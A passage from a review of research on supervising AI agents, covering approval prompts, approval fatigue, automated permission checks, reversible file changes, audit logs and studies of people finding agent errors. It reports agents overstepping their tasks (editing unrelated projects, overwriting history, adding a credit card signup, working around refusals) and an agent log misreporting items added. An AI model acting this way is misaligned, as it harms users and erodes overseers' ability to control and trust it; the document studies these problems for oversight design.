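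Using nine analyses instead of three lowered the weight on extreme results by another 0.08 and added about 26 seconds, while productive effort fell by 0.17. All three differences are so uncertain that the true effects could be zero or in the opposite direction. Three is still a reasonable choice because nine analyses take roughly three times as much computation, though the researchers did not measure this.

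The design probably exaggerates the benefit, because a real agent's single answer won't always be the most extreme one available. The researchers also departed from their preregistered plan by discarding outlying Weight of Advice scores. A more serious limitation is that no analysis suited one participant better than another. Moving towards the median makes sense when every analysis is equally defensible, but the median of the 51 ticket totals would be right only for a class with exactly 25 residents. The study therefore shows that seeing alternatives weakens people's attachment to one answer, but not whether people can pick the answer that fits their own situation.

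Like a comparison of several answers, a path map has to appear before the agent does anything irreversible, such as sending an email.

### When extra effort is worth it

None of these studies compared asking first, decision cards and path maps on the same task, so they can't show which prevents the most unsuitable results for a given amount of the user's attention. The participants also faced no real consequences from the outcome. People might check carefully with any interface if their own money were at stake, or they might stop reading the cards after months of daily use.

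Sidecar and the path maps both made people work harder, which designers normally treat as a defect. Some of the effort, such as interpreting a crowded display, was a defect that better design could reduce. But the larger increase with path maps came from the complexity of the question itself, which the single analysis had hidden. Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that saving effort can do harm, since the people who spent less time reviewing accepted more faulty plans.

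But effort doesn't guarantee good judgment. The evidence that path maps made people think more productively is weak, and the designer who read about algorithms gained nothing from it. The effort is worthwhile when a choice changes the result and depends on something only the user knows. Designers could therefore also use Zhang and colleagues' criteria for a valuable question to decide what to put on a decision card or a path map. The number of resident children meets these criteria, because the total depends on it, the price list doesn't contain it, and the teacher can find out. The agent could show the total at each fare before buying anything, and ask how many of the children live in the state.

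## Approving and correcting an agent's work as it happens

After the teacher has said how many children live in the state, the agent still has to pay for the tickets. The teacher can step in before the payment, during the run or afterwards, and each requires a different control.

| Control | What the person does | In the aquarium case |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Accepts or changes the proposed steps before the agent starts | Agrees that the agent will look up prices, work out a total and buy the tickets |
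| Action approval | Allows or refuses one action when the agent pauses to ask | Allows a payment of a stated amount |
| Interruption | Stops or redirects the agent while it is working | Notices the wrong date on the booking page and stops the run |
| Takeover | Does part of the work by hand | Fills in the number of residents, then lets the agent continue |
| Undo | Reverses something the agent has done | Cancels the order, if the aquarium gives refunds |

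Both kinds of approval make the agent wait for the person. Interruption works only if somebody is watching, and undo works only if the action's effect can be reversed.

### What a person needs to know before allowing an action

Before approving an action, a person needs to know what it will change, how far the change will reach and whether anyone can reverse it. A prompt that reads "Complete purchase?" leaves all of this out. A better one would give the total, name the card, list 50 children at the resident fare and warn that the aquarium gives no refunds. Listing the fare would also have exposed the assumption about residence.

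Programming agents usually show the command they want to run, but the command may not make its effect clear. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a user asking OpenAI's programming agent Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asks permission to run a dense script that checks whether the file exists, replaces the word and then searches for both the old word and the new one. Short commands can be just as unclear. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. A command that builds a program may also run a stranger's script that reads the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers.

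Software practitioners already consider reach and reversibility when they decide what to let an agent do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Most were more willing to grant a request if the agent was working in an isolated environment (82%) or if the access had clear limits (81%), and 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Almost all (98%) were more comfortable with read-only access. However, an agent with read-only access could still read a password and pass it on, which nobody could undo. Many respondents seemed aware of this risk, since 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

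They also asked whether the action fitted the task, which is separate from whether the agent has permission. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how.

### Approval fatigue

Better prompts help only if people read them. Approval fatigue is the tendency to allow actions without reading the prompts once they have become frequent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would allow those too.

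Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

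The decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But even the fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so frequent prompts can't fully explain the misses. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check.

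People describe their own behavior more favorably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, though 34% admitted they had become less careful over time, which some interviewees blamed on deadlines. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because software that learns from these clicks might automate decisions that users never actually considered.

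Setting rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked fewer overreaching actions than individual approval or automated review did. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decision to an approval prompt, and then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

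Fatigue and uninformative prompts both appear in real incidents. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Confirmed harm, such as deleted documents, appeared in 158 reports, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown the action's effect, so six reports involved both. People rarely report uneventful sessions, so the collection can't show how often such damage happens. The reports do suggest that most of the problem doesn't lie with users, since the model's own behaviour contributed to 168 of them and weak protections in the surrounding software to 218.

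### Automating the approval

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, has a second model check risky actions and block those it classifies as dangerous or outside what the user asked for. In August 2026 the company made this the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, and 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped.

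In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The test set was small, and its cases came from Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic does not present the check as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes work.

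### Approving a plan instead

An agent can also reduce the number of prompts by asking for one larger decision at the start, such as approval of a plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

People can miss a plan's flaws even when they read it closely. He and colleagues, cited by Sabouri and colleagues, studied agents that plan first and then act, and found that plausible but flawed plans easily mislead people. Similarly, in an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on everyday decisions, many participants accepted faulty plans unchanged.

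A plan also can't include what the agent hasn't discovered yet, such as the aquarium's separate fare for non-residents. Some systems, such as the research prototype Magentic-UI, therefore let people change the plan during the run as well, but the teacher would still need a reason to look at it again.

### Making changes reversible

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent act first and having the user review the effects before they become permanent. Their system, YoloFS, stands between the agent and the computer's files. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original untouched until the user accepts the change. It also saves a snapshot after every command and shows the agent what changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.

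Undo cannot help if the agent reads a secret, so YoloFS asks permission before it opens files in sensitive locations. The prompt names the file, and the user's answer applies to any command that tries to open it. This is more reliable than blocking particular commands, because an agent that cannot use one command to delete a file can usually find another.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a tool for tidying code also deleted documentation. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, as when a script copied a project to a new folder and then deleted the original, but those changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 permission requests per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without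 it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. Codex also averaged 0.4.

In these tests, a program rather than a person approved every request, so the results show that YoloFS asks less often than ordinary Claude Code, not that people would answer more carefully. Someone who approves 50 prompts without reading them might also approve a final list of changes without reading it, but that list would at least show a missing folder, which the original command did not.

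The potential benefit is large, since 40% of the reports with a known outcome described files or secrets that the user could not fully recover. But YoloFS can only hold back changes to files, so the user still has to decide on a payment or an email before the agent sends it.

### A model of when to check

A person can review an agent's work after every step, at intervals or only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model this choice as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When participants saw that a result was wrong, they usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

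The model turns this sequence into an expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$ and will next check after step $j$:

$$T_{i,j} = c_j + P_{\text{right}}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\left[\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V_{m-1}\right]$$

Here $c_j$ is the time to confirm the result at step $j$, $d_k$ the time to inspect step $k$ while looking for an error, $f_m$ the time to explain the correction, and $r_k$ the time the agent takes to redo step $k$. $P_{\text{right}}$ is the chance that every step since the last check is right, and $P_m$ is the chance that the first error is at step $m$. $V_j$ is the expected time from step $j$ to the end if the user checks at the best points from then on. A computer finds those points by working backwards from the last step.

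A four-step task illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of being right if all the earlier steps were right, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 seconds, and redoing one takes 20 seconds. The first run and typing corrections take the same time under any schedule, so they do not affect the comparison.

If the user checks every step, one check in five finds an error, which adds 25 seconds and another check. Each step therefore takes (10 + 0.2 × 25) / 0.8 = 18.75 seconds on average, and four steps take 75 seconds.

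If the user checks every two steps, there is a 20% chance of an error in the first of the pair. Finding it takes 5 seconds, redoing both steps takes 40, and the whole pair needs checking again. There is a 16% chance that only the second is wrong, which costs 10 seconds to find and 20 to redo and leaves one step to check again. The expected time $E$ for a pair is then

$$E = 10 + 0.2(45 + E) + 0.16(30 + 18.75)$$

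which gives 33.5 seconds, or 67 for both pairs. The same method gives 80 seconds for a single check at the end. The best schedule changes with the agent's reliability.

| Chance that each step is right | Check every step | Check every two steps | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 133 seconds | 144 seconds | 192 seconds |
| 80% | 75 seconds | 67 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 95% | 47 seconds | 30 seconds | 25 seconds |

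In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step task, the recommended schedule was to check almost every step when reliability was 70% or lower, and only at the end when it was 99%. If an agent completes a ten-step task correctly 90% of the time, its steps are right about 99% of the time. As agents improve, fewer checks will therefore be justified by the time they save.

But the model accounts only for time. It assumes that the agent can redo any step, which isn't true of a payment. The researchers suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. The model also assumes that people find the error whenever they look, but even in the small study behind it, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials.

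### Testing the model with users

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task twice, once checking at the points the model recommended and once checking only at the end. The recommended checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Each check was also quicker because people had fewer steps to think about.

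Extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

Every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error. By the researchers' reliability figures, about a third of such runs would have none, and an extra check in those only adds time, so the saving in practice would probably be smaller. The study also did not test checking after every step. In a separate simulation, checks placed at random did almost as well as the model's schedule if there were about the right number of them, so a designer may not need to calculate their exact positions.

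### Pausing at steps that matter

Sabouri and colleagues built Pista, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel, and chose when it pauses based on consequences instead of time. The eight people who did the restocking task had used an earlier prototype, which they found tedious when the steps were very small and hard to check when one step contained too much.

Pista therefore pauses when it changes data or formulas, or when it makes a decision that affects later steps, such as whether to summarize sales in a pivot table or with formulas. It groups minor operations into the same step. At each pause, it explains what it did and displays the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of each cell.

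Users can correct the current step without describing the whole task again. If later steps depend on the correction, Pista redoes them in a branch, which is a second version of the run. It keeps the original, so users can compare the two and go back. That should make users less hesitant to correct a step than they were with the prototype.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, then did one financial task with Pista and another with a baseline agent.

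| Average result | Baseline | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task's requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Problems found per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Words per prompt | 28 | 13 |
| Points covered when explaining the agent's work | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Participants wrote significantly shorter prompts with Pista and gave significantly fuller explanations of what it had done. Twelve participants felt more ownership of the result. The researchers do not report the difference in problems found as significant, and the software itself flagged some of them. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good.

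From this, the researchers conclude that meaningful oversight depends on people taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than on better ways to review the work afterwards. The baseline makes this hard to accept, because Pista's users saw far more of the work as well as seeing it earlier. The baseline was Pista with all its special features removed, so it changed the spreadsheet immediately and showed only a summary of what it had done.

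The explanations, formulas and cell ranges could also appear after a run. A fair test would need a third agent that works without pausing and then shows the same steps in the same detail. Some evidence already suggests that better review afterwards can help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested path maps that appeared after the analysis, and the maps made people rely less on extreme results.

Several participants said they trusted Pista more because they could inspect each step, and one felt less need to check thoroughly. Pista's results weren't clearly better, however, so they didn't justify more trust or less checking.

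### Interrupting and refusing

Experienced users tend to stop approving each action and instead step in when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work in response to one message), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

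These users may have learned what to watch for, or they may interrupt more only because the agent no longer stops to ask. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other beginners from the start. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm, or how many problems people missed.

A person can realistically watch a typical turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, but the very longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, six of the eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. A stop button therefore does not ensure that anyone is supervising. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing the risks of agents.

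An agent also needs a clear indication of what a refusal covers. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a program. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Looking for another method after a refusal is often helpful, since the agent may find one that avoids the risk, but sometimes the user objects to the whole approach.

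The researchers suggest letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the teacher refuses a payment from the school's card, the agent might reasonably try another saved card. An option such as "Don't buy anything yet" would rule that out too.

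## What an audit record contains and what makes it readable

Once the agent has paid for the tickets, the teacher can no longer stop it, but may still need to find out what it did. A rerun may not reproduce the output, as Sokolov notes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), so the evidence has to come from the original run.

### Log, trace, summary, explanation and audit

People often use these words loosely, but each is useful for a different question.

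| Term | Meaning | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The machine's stored record of events in a run | What happened, and when? |
| Trace | The step-by-step account that the interface shows to a person | How did the agent get from the request to the result? |
| Summary | A short account of the outcome | What did I get? |
| Explanation | An account of why the agent made a choice | Why this fare and not the other? |
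| Audit | A check of the run against what the user asked for and what the rules permitted | Should the agent have done this? |

The log usually supplies most of the evidence for an audit. Engineers often also call the machine's own record a trace, so a product that advertises "traces" may contain nothing an ordinary user could follow. An agent's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence because it may not be faithful, meaning it may not match what determined the choice.

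Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, show why an audit record needs more than the outcome. In their example, an agent orders food for a customer with an allergy to wheat or soy, and the meal makes the customer seriously ill. The customer may have been unclear, a restaurant worker may have failed to check the order, the agent may have passed on the restriction wrongly, or the model may have dropped it when summarizing the order. If the final order doesn't mention the allergy, nobody can tell from it whether the customer or the software left the allergy out.

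### Eight questions and the fields that answer them

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems that arise when people and agents try to understand each other. Two concern what a user needs to know after a run: whether the agent achieved the goal, and whether it changed anything else. In one example, an agent asked to book a flight also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. A summary of the flight booking could be accurate without mentioning the card.

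An auditor therefore needs answers to a wider set of questions, and the best source differs from one to the next.

| Question | What the record should hold | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | The exact request and any later changes | The interface |
| Who authorized it? | The approver, the time, the prompt as displayed and the rule in force | The permission system |
| What did the agent do? | Each command as the software carried it out | The software that runs the tools |
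| What changed? | The state before and after | The system that changed |
| What did the agent rely on? | The pages and files it received | The software that fetched them |
| What did it assume? | Each choice the request left open, and the value used | The agent, with a check against the request |
| What failed? | Errors, refusals, retries and abandoned attempts | The software that runs the tools |
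| What can the user undo? | The method, deadline and cost | The system that changed |

Most of these fields also appear in the prototype recorder that *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes for agents that take thousands of actions. The recorder stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, since the surrounding software may block or alter a proposal. It also stores the versions of the agent and its tools, and any work that one agent delegated to another. However, it has no separate field for the user's original request, the agent's assumptions or how to undo an action. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit trail that does link each action to the request that triggered it.

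The two designs differ on whether to record the model's reasoning. Yu would record it so that reviewers can see why the agent acted. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it can expose private information, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out makes little difference to an auditor on most of the eight questions, since establishing what the agent paid or deleted doesn't require it. The reasoning could suggest what the agent assumed, but an auditor would still need to check that.

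### Why a list of actions may not show permission

Suppose a complete log of an agent's actions includes two payments, one for tickets and one to a website for automated access. An auditor cannot tell which was a breach without knowing the agent's rules. *AgentHeal* (2026), a test of how web agents cope with blocked pages, tells its agents that a request to buy an item authorizes them to pay for that item at an authorized shop, but that any other payment, such as an access fee, needs the user's explicit permission.

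The rule in the record also has to be the one in force at the time. If the shop with the leaking kettle raised its refund limit from $100 to $150 in March, an automatic refund of $140 broke the rules in February but complied with them in April. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore record the policy version with each decision. They also keep the approval prompt that the person saw, because a click on "Allow" doesn't by itself show what the person agreed to.

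Sokolov suggests three verdicts on authorization: authorized, unauthorized and indeterminate. The third is for records too incomplete or ambiguous to decide, and it keeps an auditor from assuming that a missing approval is either harmless or a violation. Even a clear verdict of "authorized" would not have helped the aquarium teacher, who did approve the payment, because the error was in the fare.

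### What the agent cannot vouch for

If an agent reports that it paid $1,080, the report may be mistaken, or someone may have manipulated the agent. The payment service's entry is better evidence because the agent did not write it. The same applies to approvals, errors and file changes, which the surrounding software can record as they happen.

Assumptions are harder, because no outside system records a question that the agent never asked. Software could require the agent to name a source for every value it enters and then check the source. In the aquarium case, checking only that the number appears in the source would miss the assumption, because the agent typed 50 into a box for resident children and the teacher's request does contain the number 50. The check would have to establish that the teacher had said where the children live.

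Structured reports written by the agent can miss this too. When an *AgentHeal* agent finishes, it must state whether it succeeded, what it found, which sources it used, what it substituted for anything unavailable, and what blocked it. These questions are good for examining failures, but the aquarium agent could have answered all of them truthfully without mentioning residence.

### Flight recorders for agents

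In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) recommended detailed audit trails for AI systems, modelled on the flight data recorders that have helped make civil aviation safer. Analysts would use them to study near misses as well as failures. He also cited stock market "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms lose billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defined an audit trail as a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing too. UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* describes a later proposal, co-written by Shneiderman, for independent audits based on records that capture the context of a failure.

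The comparison with aircraft depends on who controls the recorder. Sokolov notes that a manufacturer seals a flight recorder and an independent investigator opens it, while an agent's log is more like a logbook that the crew write themselves. The company running the agent usually controls the software that writes the log, and may want to hide a mistake.

Cryptography can make later changes detectable. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data and that changes if the data change. Each entry $e_i$ contains the hash of the entry before it:

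$$\text{prev}_i = H(e_{i-1})$$

If someone alters a payment in entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. A forger could recompute the fingerprints in all the later entries, so the system regularly publishes a fingerprint of the latest batch on a public blockchain, which the company cannot rewrite. In tests with simulated records, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show different people different histories, and it raised no false alarms.

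However, Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee a complete record. An intact chain proves that nobody changed the entries, but an action that never reached the recorder leaves no gap in the chain. The recorder also cannot guarantee that entries are true if they were written after an attacker took over the machine.

Sokolov proposes adding a security chip that signs a measurement of the software and model in use and a fingerprint of the outcome. In a small trial, this exposed a swapped model and a forged outcome. The chip was emulated and the "model" was a stand-in, so the trial shows that the procedure can work, but not that it would withstand a real attack. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) criticizes ordinary logs as alterable, incomplete, and impossible to re-execute. NovaFabric therefore seals each run so that an auditor can replay it with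 simulated tools, without buying the tickets again.

### Logging standards

An auditor who examines agents from several companies also needs their records to use the same names for the same information. OpenObserve's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide* describes developers recording the model they called under different names: "model", "llm_model_name" or "openai.request.model". OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes the data used to monitor software, is developing standard names for model calls, tool calls and agents' steps.

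The vocabulary is still provisional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists its status as "Development", and in May 2026 the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for a stable version. The project has since moved the work to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the move took place in June, and the repository had no official release as of 21 August.

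An audit would need more than stable names. The recent additions Greptime lists cover things like tool calls, document retrieval and token counts, but none covers who approved an action or under which rule. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that such monitoring tools help a company debug its own agents but do not suit a dispute in which the company has a reason to rewrite the log.

### The aquarium purchase in four forms

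The following records are invented. Suppose the aquarium charges $18 for a child who lives in the state, $24 for one who does not, and $30 for an adult. The raw log might include these lines:

```
10:02:11 browser.open  page=/tickets        status=ok
10:02:19 browser.read  table=fares          status=ok
10:02:41 form.fill     child_res=50         status=ok
10:02:43 form.fill     child_nonres=0       status=ok
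10:02:46 form.fill     adult=6              status=ok
10:03:02 approval      amount=1080.00       result=allow
10:03:05 payment.send  amount=1080.00       order=A5521
```

A trace of the same run could look like this:

1. Opened the aquarium's ticket page and read the prices.
2. Selected 50 child tickets and 6 adult tickets.
3. Asked for approval to pay $1,080, which you gave.
4. Paid and received order number A5521.

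The summary might be a single paragraph: "Your tickets for 50 children and 6 adults are booked. The total was $1,080, which matches the prices on the aquarium's website and is within your budget. Your order number is A5521."

A receipt that fits on one screen could contain the following:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| You asked for | Tickets for 50 children aged 7 to 9 and 6 adults |
| Bought | 50 child tickets at the **resident** fare ($18 each) and 6 adult tickets ($30 each) |
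| Paid | $1,080 from the school's card |
| Assumed | All 50 children live in the state. You did not say so. If none do, the total is $1,380. |
| Based on | The aquarium's price list at 10:02 (link to a saved copy) |
| Approved by | You, at 10:03. The prompt showed the total but not the fare. |
| Problems | None reported |
| Undo | The aquarium gives no refunds |

The four forms differ in whether they reveal the assumption about residence.

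| Form | Does it reveal the assumption? |
|---|---|
| Raw log | Only to someone who knows that "child_res" means resident children |
| Trace | No |
| Summary | No |
| Receipt | Yes |

Every statement in the trace and the summary is true. The trace omits the fare because its designer turned two form fields into the phrase "child tickets", and another designer could have kept the fare. The line listing the tickets is the most dependable one on the receipt, because software can copy it from the order even if the agent never noticed it had made an assumption. The "Assumed" line is more helpful but works only if something detects the assumption.

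### A test of readability

Whether a record is readable depends on who is reading it and why. Designers can test this by checking whether a specific kind of reader can answer a specific question correctly within a set time. For the aquarium, the designer might require that nine out of ten teachers can tell within 30 seconds which fare the agent chose and whether they had asked for it. The receipt would probably pass this test, and the raw log would almost certainly fail. But the log might be the better record for a programmer who wants to know why the agent filled in that box.

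In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) ran a study close to this test. AgentGUI is a program for supervising long-running agents, and it shows each run at several levels of detail. An activity feed separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls, a timeline shows how long each activity took, a console lists the commands, and a debugging log covers each call to the model.

Eight people each examined two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent software's standard dashboard, which contained the same kinds of information. They answered set questions about the agent's activities, the time it spent, the files it produced, its commands and its errors. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although a single score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average.

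How a record is presented can therefore matter considerably even when its contents stay the same. But participants learned from the quiz where to find the relevant information, so it measured how well they could look things up, whereas the aquarium teacher didn't know there was anything to look up. A harder test would use an open question, such as whether anything about the purchase was wrong for this class. Speed is also a concern, because the eight audit questions would take 12 minutes at 90 seconds each, which is reasonable for a long research run but not for a routine purchase.

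### Making the important parts easy to find

Too much detail can hide an important entry. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages someone's social media accounts and reports every draft and schedule change. The user gets dozens of notices and misses one about a post that now coincides with a sensitive event. The researchers suggest showing an overview first and letting people open the details. The overview works best if it groups actions by consequence, with payments, sent messages and deletions at the top and page loads collapsed.

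In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found that only 297 of the 1,177 steps in 96 web-agent runs helped to trace or verify the final answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their system, also called HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages the answer relied on, and discards blocked pages and abandoned plans. This suits someone checking the answer to an apartment search. But an audit view has to keep the failed attempts, because an attempt to get past a login page could be the most important step in the run for someone checking the agent's conduct.

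An ordinary link from a claim to its evidence may open a page without the filters or sorting that the agent applied. HANSEL restores these settings and highlights the relevant passage, so a user can see, for example, that the agent searched the wrong town. But it loads the live page, where a price may have changed by the time of an audit, so a record meant to last also needs a saved copy of the page.

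A before-and-after comparison is often clearer than a list of commands, because it shows the effect directly. It can also expose side effects if it covers more than the user asked about. A comparison limited to the flight booking would miss the new credit card.

When people and agents work on the same material, a single activity feed for both, as in Linear, shows whether a colleague changed something before or after the agent did. The entries need plain wording. Cheng, Cheng and Siu reproduce a log from an agent that writes group emails. The most important event in it, a person's request to change a date to October 31, appears among entries with labels such as "process_who" and "process_when", which describe how the software arranged the approval.

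Consistent fields also help with searching. In simulated incidents, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked up decisions made by the agent's safety rules. Every result of a search by field was relevant, compared with about one in 77 results of a plain text search.

### Storage, privacy and monitoring of staff

Recording events can take little time and storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so a run of 10,000 events took up roughly 5 megabytes. Publishing the fingerprints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Saved pages, files and screenshots take up far more space.

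Audit records also create a privacy risk, because the details an auditor needs could also be useful to a thief. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of prompts and answers by default, which protects users but may remove the request an auditor needs to see. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt the contents and give each event its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand and prove that they are authentic. This protection depends on the company choosing what to disclose, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for instance through a court order, can read everything in it. A company could also delete old contents without breaking the chain, which contains only fingerprints.

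A record of an agent's work also records the people who supervise it. The email agent's log includes the approver's address and the correction they typed, and Cheng, Cheng and Siu describe a dashboard that charts how often people intervene. Such a chart could help a company find steps where its agents need more supervision. But a manager could also use approval times to rank employees by speed, which would reward those who click "Allow" without reading. To prevent this, a company could keep approvers' names out of routine reports and release them only to investigate a particular incident.

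## Whether people find errors by reading the trace

Someone checking an agent's work usually doesn't know whether it contains an error, let alone where, unlike the people who answered set questions with AgentGUI. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find such errors in the work of a web agent called Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

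### How Magentic-UI shows its work

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe an employee using the prototype to book a shuttle to work. The agent proposes a plan, and the employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point before accepting it. During the run, the employee takes over the agent's browser to choose a different seat, then enters the payment details and approves the booking. Afterwards, the employee reviews the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle.

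The trace has several layers for this last check. Each step of the plan is a heading with the agent's actions beneath it. When a step is finished, the software hides its actions and shows a summary. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

### Three tasks and 31 attempts

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once, because people often do something else while an agent works. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The researchers then checked every attempt that had not run out of time or hit a technical fault.

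| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 | An item was missing from the cart |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site in a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer recipes |
| Work out what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a youth price it could not find |

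In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three added items, and the participant read and believed it, but the agent had added only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped, because the log was wrong.

The agent guessed the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer. The real aquarium also had a resident fare, and the agent assumed that the family lived outside the state. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to apply them.

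Whether the agent assumed that the user was a resident seems to have depended on the website's layout. On the aquarium's site, where residents had to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the user was not a resident. It consistently assumed the opposite on the site of a children's museum, which listed all its prices on one page.

Participants also changed their minds about what counted as correct. Some added food to the order after seeing the menu. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that was good enough. Of the three people who noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. A checklist written at the start of a run would not have included these decisions.

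The failure counts measure how the person and the agent did together. They don't show how many errors people caught and corrected, or how often someone noticed a problem but couldn't get the agent to fix it. The researchers also judged leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

### A flowchart, a cited summary and a specification

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays of a finished run. They made the displays by hand to test the designs before building software to generate them.

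The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined in order. The citation design was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, then the assumptions the agent had made. For a Friday train fare, one requirement would be that the search covered only Fridays. For the price of a museum membership, one assumption might be that the user didn't want to bring guests.

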